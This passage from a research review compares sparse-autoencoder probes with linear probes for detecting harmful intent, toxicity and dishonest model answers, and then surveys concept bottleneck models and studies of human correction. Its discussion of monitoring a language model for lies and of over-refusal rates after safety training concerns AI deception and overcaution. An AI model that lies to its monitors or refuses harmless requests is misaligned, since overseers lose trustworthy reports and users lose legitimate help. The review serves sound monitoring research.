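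This experiment used 4,046 training examples, so it didn't test label scarcity. It does weaken the assumption that an SAE will have a latent, or a small group of latents, for a concept that matters to people, and the hope for fewer labels depends on that assumption. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority, citing these results and other negative findings. Two of its members, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote the 113-dataset study, so the two results aren't fully independent.

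Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what such experiments can prove about SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a classifier restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. Nanda replied that a large gap still counts against SAEs. He said that either harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or the SAE failed to find it, and that people need to detect harmful intent in both cases.

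Marks's objection has some force here because both main comparisons used labels to select the latents, and nobody had to know what the latents meant. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people read the latents and decide which to keep. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar with a language model in place of people. On three tasks where SAE probes generalised badly, they had OpenAI's o1 rank the top eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were.

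On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on unfamiliar texts by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the probes had lost by moving to those texts. In one of these tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", the top-ranked latent was described as "mentions of living rooms". Its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after they were translated into French, and it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Choosing the latent by its description would have saved labels, but the description left out that the latent mainly recognised the phrase in English.

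### Newer tests with very few labels

Sometimes only one kind of example is scarce. A company that monitors a language model for dishonesty may have thousands of records of normal behaviour but only three confirmed lies. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) trained probes with 1 to 10 positive examples on two tasks. The tasks were detecting spam, with 1,750 normal emails as negative examples, and detecting dishonest answers, with 340 honest answers as negative examples.

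They tested SAE probes with 1,024 latents alongside several kinds of probe on the raw activations. The table gives average changes in AUC for the five best probes when they were trained on all available negative examples instead of equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

| Positive examples | Spam | Dishonest answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 10 | +0.045 | +0.055 |
| 50 to 150 | 0.000 | +0.007 |

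So extra negative examples help when positive ones are very scarce, and a probe doesn't need interpretable units to benefit from them. Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling them with real emails. When they generated 10 or 20 times as many, the average result got worse, although SAE probes kept improving.

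The spam test was easy in one respect, because Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that Gemma-2-9B already classified correctly when prompted with a few examples. They wanted to separate the probe's mistakes from the model's, but this choice also means that the prompt would have scored perfectly on the test emails. Anyone who needs a spam filter and has few labels could prompt the model instead, though it would cost more to run. A probe is more valuable for detecting something like dishonesty, where the model's answer may itself be dishonest.

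An ordinary SAE reconstructs the activations at one token, so many of its latents can end up representing particular words and punctuation. The Cross-Chunk SAE in *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the average activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and predicts the average for a neighbouring passage in the same document. Neighbouring passages usually share a subject but not their exact wording, so this training should favour latents that represent the subject.

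They used the SAEs to sort scientific papers into eight fields, with 1 to 256 labelled papers per field. Cross-Chunk had the highest accuracy averaged over these amounts. It was also the most accurate on papers from later years, at 82.9%.

Both results compare SAEs with other SAEs. The classification test doesn't include a probe on the raw activations, so it can't show whether any of the SAEs reduced the need for labels. Wang and colleagues did train an ordinary dense network to predict neighbouring passages, as a reference for how well an SAE could do so. Using that network's outputs in the classification test would have shown whether the gain came from the latents or just from learning to predict the next passage.

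Another of their results suggests that more meaningful latents aren't enough to make classification more accurate. A third SAE, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs the average activations of its input passage. In a sample of its latents, 34.8% tracked a recognisable high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for a standard BatchTopK SAE. But when they gave each later paper the most common field among its ten nearest earlier papers, accuracy was 73.6% with Mean-Chunk, 74.5% with BatchTopK and 77.4% with Cross-Chunk. This test used about 2,000 labelled papers, so the pattern might differ with only a few.

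*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with better controls, comparing 20 selected latents with 20 random ones and with a probe on all the raw activations. But the test uses up to 2,000 labelled texts per class, so it also doesn't show whether the latents help when labels are scarce.

### A toxicity detector made of a few latents

The most favourable result for SAEs is in *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026). The team, which develops the Qwen language models, released SAEs for them and used some to detect toxic language in 13 languages without training a classifier on the latents.

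For each language, the researchers took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts. They scored every latent by

(share of toxic texts that activate it) − (share of clean texts that activate it),

counting a text if the latent was active at any token. A latent that is active in 70% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones scores 0.65. They kept between one and ten of the highest-scoring latents from a single layer. The finished detector flags a text as toxic if any of these latents is active anywhere in it.

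In English, this rule had an F1 score above 0.90 with both models tested, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Flagging every text would have given 0.67, because half of the test texts were toxic. Using more than a couple of latents helped little, as one might expect from a rule that flags a text when any of its latents is active. If ten latents are each active on 2% of clean texts, independently of one another, the rule wrongly flags 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of clean texts.

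The researchers then cut the labelled data to 10%, or about 400 texts per language, and the detector kept about 99% of its performance on average across the languages. They conclude that a small labelled set is enough once a good SAE exists.

But the 99% comes from comparing the detector with itself, trained on 400 labelled texts instead of 4,000. An ordinary probe might also lose very little with fewer labels. The researchers didn't train one for comparison, although Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe linear probing as the standard baseline for monitoring a model's activations. The researchers also didn't ask a language model directly whether the texts were toxic, which would have required no labels. Their result shows that a few hundred labels are enough to train a good SAE detector, but not whether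 another method would need more, so it doesn't contradict the result of Kantamneni and colleagues.

The F1 scores are also slightly inflated, because the researchers report the layer that did best on the test texts. This probably matters little, because when they chose a layer using only the labelled texts, by picking the one that contained the highest-scoring latent, it was usually the best layer or close to it.

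Reusing labels across languages can also reduce the number needed. Latents that the researchers selected with English texts also worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French, without any labels in those languages. They were much less reliable in Arabic and Chinese, and especially in Amharic. This result is more encouraging than the one for the "living room" latent, perhaps because toxicity is less tied to one phrase. An ordinary probe trained on English might transfer just as well, but the researchers didn't test this.

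The rule's clearest advantage is that people can check it. When it flags a text, they can see which latent was active and at which word. That could help them find the cause of a false alarm, even if the rule needs as many labels as an ordinary probe.

### Using latents to decide what data to add

In the toxicity detector, labels select the latents, and nobody needs to know what the latents mean. In a second experiment, *Qwen-Scope* makes direct use of their meanings. The goal was to train Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Training data for this often miss rare kinds of harmful request, so the researchers used an SAE to look for gaps:

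1. A language model reads a short description of each latent and judges whether it is relevant to safety.
2. The researchers check which of the relevant latents are never active on a sample of the existing training data.
3. GPT-4 writes new requests based on the descriptions of these missing latents. Some of the requests are direct and others resemble jailbreaks. Another model writes suitable responses.
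4. The researchers keep a new request only if it activates the intended latent.

With the same number of synthetic examples, this method activated 99.74% of the target latents, while general safety-related requests left many of them inactive. The method's last step partly guarantees this result by removing any example that fails to activate its target. A model's behavior after training on the data is a more informative test. In the table, "real" examples come from an existing dataset, WildJailbreak, and every model also trained on 50,000 general instructions.

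| Safety training data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real + 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real + 4,000 feature-targeted | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 40,000 real | 16.5% | 43.0% | 70.25% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

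Training on 4,000 targeted examples plus 4,000 real ones gave almost as high an overall accuracy as training on 120,000 real ones. Accuracy was also nearly six percentage points higher than with a mixture that used random synthetic examples, which shows that adding synthetic data wasn't enough by itself.

Safety accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two error rates, though, and the gain came entirely from refusing fewer harmless requests. Slightly more harmful requests succeeded with the targeted mixture than with 8,000 real examples (24.0% against 22.0%). Reducing needless refusals is worthwhile, but the purpose of looking for missing latents was to teach the model to refuse rare kinds of harmful request, and these results don't show that it got better at refusing harmful requests.

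The rate of needless refusals also varied a lot when only the amount of real data changed, from 34.5% with 8,000 real examples to 43.0% with 40,000 and 21.5% with 120,000. With one result for each mixture, it's hard to tell how much of the 14-point drop from targeted data would recur if the experiment were repeated.

The experiment also doesn't show that the method needs fewer human labels, because GPT-4 wrote the requests in WildJailbreak too, and the Qwen researchers followed nearly the same recipe for their synthetic data. The benefit, if real, is that training needs fewer examples when they are better chosen, and choosing them may not require the SAE. The random synthetic data had no comparable plan for covering different topics, so a fairer comparison would have a language model list many kinds of harmful and harmless requests and then write examples of each.

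## How does correcting a concept change a model's answer?

Concept labels don't always reduce the total number of labels needed, but they let people correct a CBM while using it. In a concept intervention, a person replaces a wrong concept value and the model recomputes its answer. This requires no retraining and affects only that case.

### Replacing a value

Suppose a CBM uses two signs to decide whether a knee x-ray shows arthritis. It multiplies its predicted probability of a bone spur by a weight of 2.0 and that of joint narrowing by 1.5, then adds the two results and a bias of −2.0. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the total into a probability. If the predictions are 0.9 for the spur and 0.2 for narrowing, the probability of arthritis is

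σ(2.0 × 0.9 + 1.5 × 0.2 − 2.0) = σ(0.1) ≈ 0.52.

A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its value to 0. The probability becomes

σ(2.0 × 0 + 1.5 × 0.2 − 2.0) = σ(−1.7) ≈ 0.15.

The value for joint narrowing stays at 0.2, because correcting one concept in a basic CBM has no effect on the others.

Many CBMs pass on each concept's logit, the number that the sigmoid would turn into a probability. A person can't correct a concept in these models by entering 0 or 1, because a logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5 and a logit of 1 means 0.73. Complete certainty would require an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues therefore entered the 95th percentile of the concept's logits across the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent".

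Almudévar and colleagues object that this rule ignores how the values are distributed. For example, if only 3% of training images show a concept, even the 95th percentile is probably a value from an image without it. In their model, they train each yes-or-no unit to stay near 3 when its concept is present and near −3 when it is absent. A correction then sets the unit to a value that the second half of the model has often received in training.

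Another option is to pass on probabilities instead of logits. When Koh and colleagues tried this with their joint bird model, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

### What correct values do to accuracy

Most experiments on concept intervention simulate the person with a program that looks up the concept's true value in the dataset and enters it. The results therefore show how much a person who never made a mistake could help.

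On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected the concepts in a fixed order chosen using separate data. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the "true" values came from a single radiologist, so Koh and colleagues suggest that one radiologist and the model together might do better than either alone, though showing this would require careful studies with people.

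The benefit also depends on how the model was trained. Without corrections, the independent CBM did slightly worse than the others, but it had the lowest error when all ten concepts were corrected. It was the only one whose second half had been trained on true concept values, the kind that corrections supply. A joint x-ray model trained with very little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01) got slightly worse when given the correct values, because its units did not match the concepts well.

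A model's accuracy before corrections doesn't reliably predict how much corrections will help. Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer second half of their x-ray model with a single linear layer. Accuracy was similar at first, but corrections helped less, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Skirzyński and colleagues found a clearer case with their drawings of robots. Their model couldn't detect whether a robot had knees, so forcing it to ignore knees made it more accurate. But knees were the concept that most often needed correcting. With a full set of corrections, the model that ignored knees gained only 1 to 2 percentage points in accuracy, compared with about 8 for the original.

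### Choosing what to ask

A person who has to check all 112 attributes of a bird might as well look up the species. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several ways to choose which concepts to check first:

- Uncertainty: choose the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5.
- Contribution: choose the concept with the most influence on the current answer, measured by its value times the answer's sensitivity to it.
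- Expected change: choose the concept whose correction should change the answer most.
- Expected certainty: choose the concept whose correction should leave the model most certain of its answer.

For a concept with predicted probability p, the expected change is

(1 − p) × KL(answer if absent ‖ current answer) + p × KL(answer if present ‖ current answer),

where KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

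Uncertainty is the simplest of these rules, but it can select questions that barely affect the model's answer. Suppose the arthritis model has a third sign with a predicted probability of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1. The uncertainty rule selects this sign to ask about first, although either answer would change the probability of arthritis by only about one percentage point. The expected-change rule would select joint narrowing or the spur instead.

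Still, choosing by uncertainty halved the error on the birds after 12 corrections, while choosing at random took 43. The advantage was smaller when one question covered a whole group of related attributes, such as all the possible wing colours. Halving the error then took 7 of the 28 groups when choosing by uncertainty and 11 when choosing at random. The second comparison is probably more realistic, since a person who can see that a wing is black doesn't need separate questions about red, white and brown.

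The expected-change rule recomputes the answer about twice for every concept. Shin and colleagues measured about 0.03 milliseconds per recomputation, so 112 concepts take about 7 milliseconds, whereas the dataset's annotators needed about 0.7 seconds per concept. When many images shared a limited number of questions, asking more questions about the difficult images also helped.

No rule was best everywhere. On the birds, expected certainty did worse than random choice when the model had sequential or joint training.

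In a Sudoku test by Skirzyński and colleagues, the model defers uncertain boards to a person. They measure saved work as the share of boards the model decides, minus the average share of the 27 concepts per board that people check. With blurry images, a standard CBM decided 58.8% of boards without help. Checking up to three concepts on each deferred board raised the share decided to 70.6% and the saved work to 66.6%. Checking every concept on those boards raised the share decided to 88.5%, but the saved work stayed at 66.6% because the extra checking took as much work as it saved.

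### When correct values raise the error

Correct concept values can also make a model's answers worse. Shin and colleagues tested models that used 22 concepts to tell benign from malignant cases in SkinCon, a set of 3,230 photographs of skin conditions. In sequential and joint models, corrections raised the error under every rule they tested for choosing which concepts to correct. None of the four concept weights they tried in joint training fixed this. Only independent training avoided the problem, but its error was still about 29% with every concept corrected, compared with 50% for guessing.

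The two suspected causes are that leaked information is lost and that the 22 concepts don't contain enough information to separate the classes. In a test of missing concepts on artificial data, a full set of corrections reduced the error to zero when every relevant concept was available, but left it at about 13% when half the concepts were hidden.

One missing concept can cancel the benefit of correcting the others. When Skirzyński and colleagues gave a concept bottleneck model (CBM) the concepts that determined a robot's type, corrections raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, compared with 88% for a standard network. They then replaced the general concept of foot shape with six specific shapes from the training data, but 40% of the test robots had other foot shapes. With every listed concept corrected, the CBM correctly classified 77% of these robots and 92% of the rest, which left it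 about two points behind the standard network overall.

A model could get information missing from its concepts through a route that bypasses them. But *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) notes that recent studies found such models lose significant performance when people correct them on unfamiliar kinds of data.

The bird results look much better partly because researchers usually use the majority-vote attributes, so each correction also supplies information about the species. With these labels, correcting every attribute reduced the error to zero. When Shin and colleagues used each photograph's own labels instead, random and uncertainty-based corrections didn't reduce the error at all.

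Most photographs of black terns show black underparts, but a few show white ones. A model trained on majority labels needs the value "black" to identify the species, even for a bird with white underparts. A person who changes the value to "white" to match such a photograph could therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one.

A similar problem arises when part of the bird is out of sight. Some researchers enter 0 for the attributes of a hidden wing, but in the model these zeros mean that the wing isn't black, isn't brown, and so on. Shin and colleagues tested this practice on photographs where the model had predicted every concept correctly. As they entered more values, the error rose to more than seven times its original level. Koh and colleagues had avoided this problem by correcting only visible parts.

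### Getting more out of each correction

In a basic CBM, a person who corrects "white wings" may also have to correct "white belly", although the two often go together. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network that updates the remaining concepts after each correction. The network trains on the concept labels that the CBM already uses. A program corrects one concept at a time, and the network learns to predict the true values of the others. It never changes a value that the person has entered. The system also uses the updated predictions to choose which concept the person should check next, so the person doesn't have to check concepts that the network can now infer.

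With the extra network, a sequential CBM reached 93.9% accuracy on the birds after about 16 corrected groups, compared with about 24 without it. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, it reached 98% after 12 corrections instead of 19. These datasets suit the method unusually well because all images of a class have the same concept values, so a few correct values can nearly identify the class, which determines the rest. On celebrity faces, where the values differ from photograph to photograph, the concept predictions improved much less.

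Other models build the relationships between concepts into their predictions. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the covariance of the concepts, a measure of how they vary together. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* computes the probabilities of whole combinations of concepts. It had the best accuracy over a series of corrections on all three datasets tested, whether the concepts to correct were chosen at random, by uncertainty, or by how much they would reveal about the answer. With random selection, no model could gain from choosing better concepts to correct, so that result suggests the method makes better use of each correction.

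Corrections can also help with later images. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, add a memory that works in three steps:

1. When a person corrects an image, the system stores the correction with the network's internal activations for that image.
2. For each new image, it finds the stored mistake with the most similar activations.
3. If the two are close enough, it applies the stored correction to the new image. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

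The researchers set the limit for "close enough" as high as they could without reducing accuracy on data with known answers. They compared the memory with further training on the same corrected examples. The digit tasks are to recognize a digit and say whether it is odd or even.

| Test | CBM | With memory | With further training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds, altered photographs | 64.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
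| Digits, very few 9s in training | 91.2% | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| Digits, misleading colours in training | 68.6% | 74.9% | 88.1% |

The memory improved on the plain CBM in all three tests, but further training did better in two of them. The bird test also suited the memory, which held corrections for the original photographs and had to apply them to blurred or recoloured copies. Steinmann and colleagues point out that a memory takes little work to update, and that people can inspect it and delete a bad correction. These are advantages over retraining, though they don't make the model more accurate.

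A third approach prepares the model for corrections while it is still learning. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) describes a model, IntCEM, that receives simulated corrections during training and learns which concepts to ask about. As Singhi and colleagues summarise it, the part of the loss that concerns the answer is

[loss before corrections + γᵀ × loss after corrections] / (1 + γᵀ),

where T is the number of corrections and γ is at least 1. With γ = 1.1 and ten corrections, for example, an error after the corrections counts about 2.6 times as much as one before them. This directly addresses the weakness of ordinary joint training, in which the second half of the model never has to use a corrected value. Adding Singhi and colleagues' realignment network to IntCEM improved the concept predictions further, but accuracy on the final task improved less.

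Reducing leakage also seems to make corrections more effective. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) limits how much extra information the concept units carry and reports that accuracy then rises with each additional group of corrected concepts.

### People who make mistakes

All of these methods make the model depend more on what the person enters. Huang and colleagues found that models that gained more from correct values also tended to lose more from incorrect ones. A model that responds strongly to corrections is therefore better only if the corrections are accurate enough.

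Skirzyński and colleagues tested this on the robots with three sources of corrections: the true values, a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every concept, and a language model that looks at the image. These are the results for the CBM with the right set of concepts:

| Concepts corrected per robot | True values | 80% expert | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
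| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All uncertain ones | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

One answer from the simulated expert helps, but further answers undo part of the gain. This is most likely because the first question usually concerns something the model can't detect, such as the knees. Later answers often replace predictions that were already right.

The language model was also right about 80% of the time, but its errors were concentrated on the knees, where it did no better than chance. Averaged over this concept set and the one with missing foot shapes, the expert's answers produced 42% of the gain that true values produced, and the language model's only 11%. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers about knees, the gains swapped too. So a helper's overall accuracy matters less than their accuracy on the concepts that the model gets wrong.

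This suggests that the model should learn when a particular person is worth asking. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a CBM that can hand over any concept, or the final answer, to a person. The training objective charges 1 for a wrong value, whoever supplied it, and an extra λ for each question. Here λ is the cost of asking and has nothing to do with the weight on concepts in joint training. Ideally, the model asks only when

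its own chance of error > the person's chance of error + λ.

If the model has a 30% chance of error and the person has a 20% chance, asking the person is worthwhile when the penalty for asking, λ, is 0.05 but not when it is 0.15. To learn when to ask, the model needs records of the person's answers on training examples, which means more annotation.

In one example, the model asked simulated annotators about 5 of the 112 attributes of a sparrow whose underparts were partly behind grass and whose back was hard to see. Some of their answers were wrong, but together they changed the model's prediction to the right species. Over the whole bird dataset, the annotators made so many mistakes that the model did no better when it could ask them about concepts than when it could ask them only for the final answer.

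Pugnana and colleagues also included a standard network that had no concepts but could leave the final answer to a person, which directly tests whether concepts make a person's help more valuable. They used 10,000 photographs of ten kinds of object, with final answers that real people had given earlier and simulated concept answers that were always right. When there was no penalty for asking, the CBM reached 98.4% accuracy and the standard network 94.7%. At the highest penalty tested, λ = 0.5, where asking was rarely worthwhile, the standard network reached 87.8% and the CBM 82.9%.

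## Do people decide better when they can see and correct a model's concepts?

Most of the reported gains from correcting a model's concepts come from experiments in which a program looks up the true values and substitutes them. A person has to notice that a value is wrong, know the right one and bother to change it. The person usually makes the final decision too. A fair test therefore measures whether people who can see and correct the concepts decide correctly more often than people who see only the model's answer.

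Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran such a test with 705 participants. Of these, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each task had its own CBM with six concepts, such as time pressure for the emails and a striped chest for the birds. Participants got one of four kinds of support:

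- No support: they saw only the email or photograph.
- Label only: they also saw the model's answer.
- Fixed concepts: they saw the answer and which of the six concepts the model had detected.
- Correctable concepts: they could also click on a concept to switch it on or off, and see whether the answer changed.

Everyone classified ten items without finding out whether they were right. The model was right on eight of the ten, so a person who accepted all its answers would have scored 80%.

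| Task | No support | Label only | Fixed concepts | Correctable concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

On the emails, all three kinds of support were significantly better than none, but they didn't differ significantly from one another. On the sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than unaided people. But when Bogani and colleagues compared these two groups directly with the group that saw only a label, the difference wasn't significant, so the results don't show that concepts are better than a label alone. The groups that saw concepts scored only two or three percentage points above the 80% that people could have got by accepting every answer.

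Seeing concepts helped people most clearly on emails that the model got wrong. People who saw fixed concepts classified 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. The model was wrong on a fifth of the items, so this 13-point advantage adds less than three points to overall accuracy. The sparrow task showed no significant difference of this kind.

The email task may also have favoured concepts. Bogani and colleagues removed sender addresses and other identifying details, partly so that participants couldn't rely on clues that the model didn't use. Outside an experiment, people would have those clues and might need the concepts less.

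### The people who made corrections

About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did (31 of 87 for the emails and 30 of 86 for the sparrows). Excluding them raises accuracy with correctable concepts to 86% on the sparrows, significantly above the 79% for the label alone, but makes no difference on the emails.

People who chose to click on concepts may simply have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but doubt that it fully explains the result, because the same exclusion didn't help on the emails. That argument assumes that motivation matters equally in both tasks, but extra care may well help more with unfamiliar birds than with ordinary emails. The label-only group presumably had unmotivated people too, and its average still included them. The difference was also only just significant (p = 0.049), so it is suggestive at best.

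Participants were more likely to change the model's wrong concept values than its right ones. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. On the emails, they changed 22% and 9%. Sparrow participants were right on 88% of the items where they changed something and 79% of the others, while email participants were about equally accurate on both (82% and 83%).

Being able to correct concepts made people somewhat more confident than unaided people on the sparrow task, but not on the email task. Overall trust in the model didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of support, but in both tasks, participants who had changed concepts agreed less strongly that the system could do better than a novice than the label-only group did. This isn't necessarily bad, since the model was wrong on two items in ten and these participants had looked at it most closely.

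Lower trust does harm if it leads people to reject a right answer. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow task, Bogani and colleagues examined items where the model's answer was right but some of its concepts were wrong. More concept errors seemed to make people who could not correct the concepts less likely to accept the answer, while people who could correct them showed no such tendency. The effect was small and no item had more than two concept errors, so the evidence is weak. But models commonly reach right answers with some wrong concepts. In *ReCAP* (2026), which tests medical models that check concepts one at a time, 27% of the strongest earlier method's correct diagnoses relied on at least one wrong concept.

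### Skin clinicians and Blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology and 104 people, mostly university staff and students, who played Blackjack.

Each clinician looked at ten photographs and decided whether each one showed a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 concepts and was right on seven of the ten. Clinicians could move a slider for each concept. Seven clinicians did, making 93 adjustments, of which only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. Clinicians who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, and those who didn't were right 78.0% of the time. Everyone saw both the model's answer and its concepts, so the experiment can't show what the concepts added.

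In Furby and colleagues' Blackjack experiment, some players saw only the model's recommended move. The model's concepts described the cards, for example the total of the player's hand. One version of the model recommended the best move 98.9% of the time. The researchers made the other less accurate (81.3%) by training it on cards with differently drawn aces and sevens.

| Model | Recommended move only | Move and concepts |
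| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate | 78.1% | 81.4% |

Players chose the best move significantly more often when they saw the concepts (p = 0.042, one-sided test on the two models together). Using sliders to change the concepts brought no significant further gain, though it seemed to help with the less accurate model. Among players who had sliders for that model but no maps of the image regions behind each concept, those who used the sliders chose the best move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for those who didn't. With the more accurate model, slider users did slightly worse than non-users. But each group had only 13 people before it was divided into users and non-users, so either difference could easily be chance.

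Furby and colleagues conclude that CBMs are easier to understand than ordinary networks, but that people have to experiment with the concepts to get the full benefit. The players' behaviour partly supports this. They made fewer changes over time when the model's concepts were right, but kept changing about two per game when the concepts were wrong. Their ratings of the explanations are less convincing. With the accurate model, players who saw concepts gave an average score of 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.74 from players who saw no explanation.

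The study also measured trust by how often people's choices matched the model's. When clinicians changed no concepts, they agreed with the model on 82% of images, more than its 70% accuracy justified. When they changed concepts, they agreed with its original diagnosis on 66%. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that changing concepts helps people trust the model to the right degree. But clinicians may have changed concepts because they already doubted the diagnosis, which would produce the same pattern.

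In Blackjack, players agreed with the model more often when they changed concepts (87% compared with 77%), though their accuracy didn't rise significantly. Furby and colleagues see a risk of misplaced trust. However, they counted a player as agreeing if the chosen move matched any of the model's recommendations, before or after the changes. Agreement with the original recommendation was 77% in both cases, so players weren't any more willing to accept the model's first answer. They had more recommendations to agree with, including ones produced by their own changes.

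### Concepts as a second opinion for doctors

Larger trials have tested whether seeing concepts helps doctors, without letting them change the concepts. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) had 116 clinicians distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Their model detects characteristics such as grey patterns or white lines and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The clinicians worked first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with the characteristics it had detected as well.

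The clinicians' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 66.2% alone and 72.3% with the model's diagnosis. Adding the characteristics raised it to 73.2%, which wasn't a significant gain. With the characteristics, 52 clinicians did better than with the diagnosis alone and 34 did worse. The clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12%, and their trust in the model's diagnoses rose by 18%. They also accepted slightly more of the model's wrong diagnoses (68%, up from 63%), although this difference could be chance. Explanations could do harm if they make doctors more confident without making them more accurate.

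A later trial, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. The 76 dermatologists saw only the explanation that the model was most confident about, instead of all its explanations. Their balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% with the model's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, so the gain was less than half an image per person, and 20 of them got worse.

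The dermatologists always saw the images first with the diagnosis alone and then again with the explanation. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors rarely remember individual medical images. Even if so, practice with the task could have helped, and no control group repeated the task without explanations. This newer model also computes its diagnosis and its characteristics in separate output layers, much like the multitask models that Koh and colleagues used as a control, so any benefit from the explanations came without a bottleneck.

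Few other studies test this with doctors. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-imaging models. Six of these used concepts, and only two used concept bottlenecks. About two thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept a model's mistakes. Two found that explanations helped, two found harm, and the other two found no effect or a mixed one.

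*Clinical validation of explainable AI for fetal growth scans* (Bashir, Lin and colleagues, 2025), one of the larger studies in the review, involved 46 clinicians at six hospitals. The clinicians found one type of explanation that outlines structures in the scan useful in 72.4% of cases. This is encouraging, but clinicians can find an explanation useful without making better decisions. Developers of newer models often leave trials with doctors for later. For example, *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) describes a formal evaluation by radiologists as an important next step.

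The same pattern appears with other kinds of explanation. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, had ten clinicians estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, with help from a model that explains its estimates by showing similar parts of earlier scans. The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with the explanation too. The improvement from adding the explanation wasn't significant, and some clinicians did worse with it. Nothing known about the clinicians beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would benefit.

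### Why people gain less than simulations suggest

Simulations assume that the person knows which concept values are wrong, which nobody knows in practice. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), which tests a concept-based model for cancer images, a program replaced every wrong concept value with the true one. This raised the AUC by 0.139 for lung nodules, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.011 for masses. The paper acknowledges the assumption.

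Participants in Bogani and colleagues' experiments left most wrong values as they were and changed some right ones. Suppose a model gets 90% of its concept values right. Over ten items with six concepts each, it would show 6 wrong values and 54 right ones. If people changed values at the same rates as in the sparrow task, they would fix about 2 errors and introduce about 3. At the email rates, they would fix about 1 and introduce about 5. Their changes would make the values more accurate overall only if the model got more than about 13% of them wrong at the sparrow rates, or about 29% at the email rates.

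This overstates the damage, because the instructions also invited participants to change concepts to see what would happen. But it suggests that people's corrections are most useful when a model makes many concept errors, which fits the Blackjack results.

Even good corrections may not improve a model's answers. Furby and colleagues repeated the usual intervention test with the values people had actually entered. The clinicians' changes generally improved the accuracy of the concepts or left it about the same, but mostly didn't improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues suspect that people and models rely on different concepts to reach an answer. They cite earlier work in which people disagreed widely about which concepts an image showed, and a model given their choices did worse than one using its own predictions.

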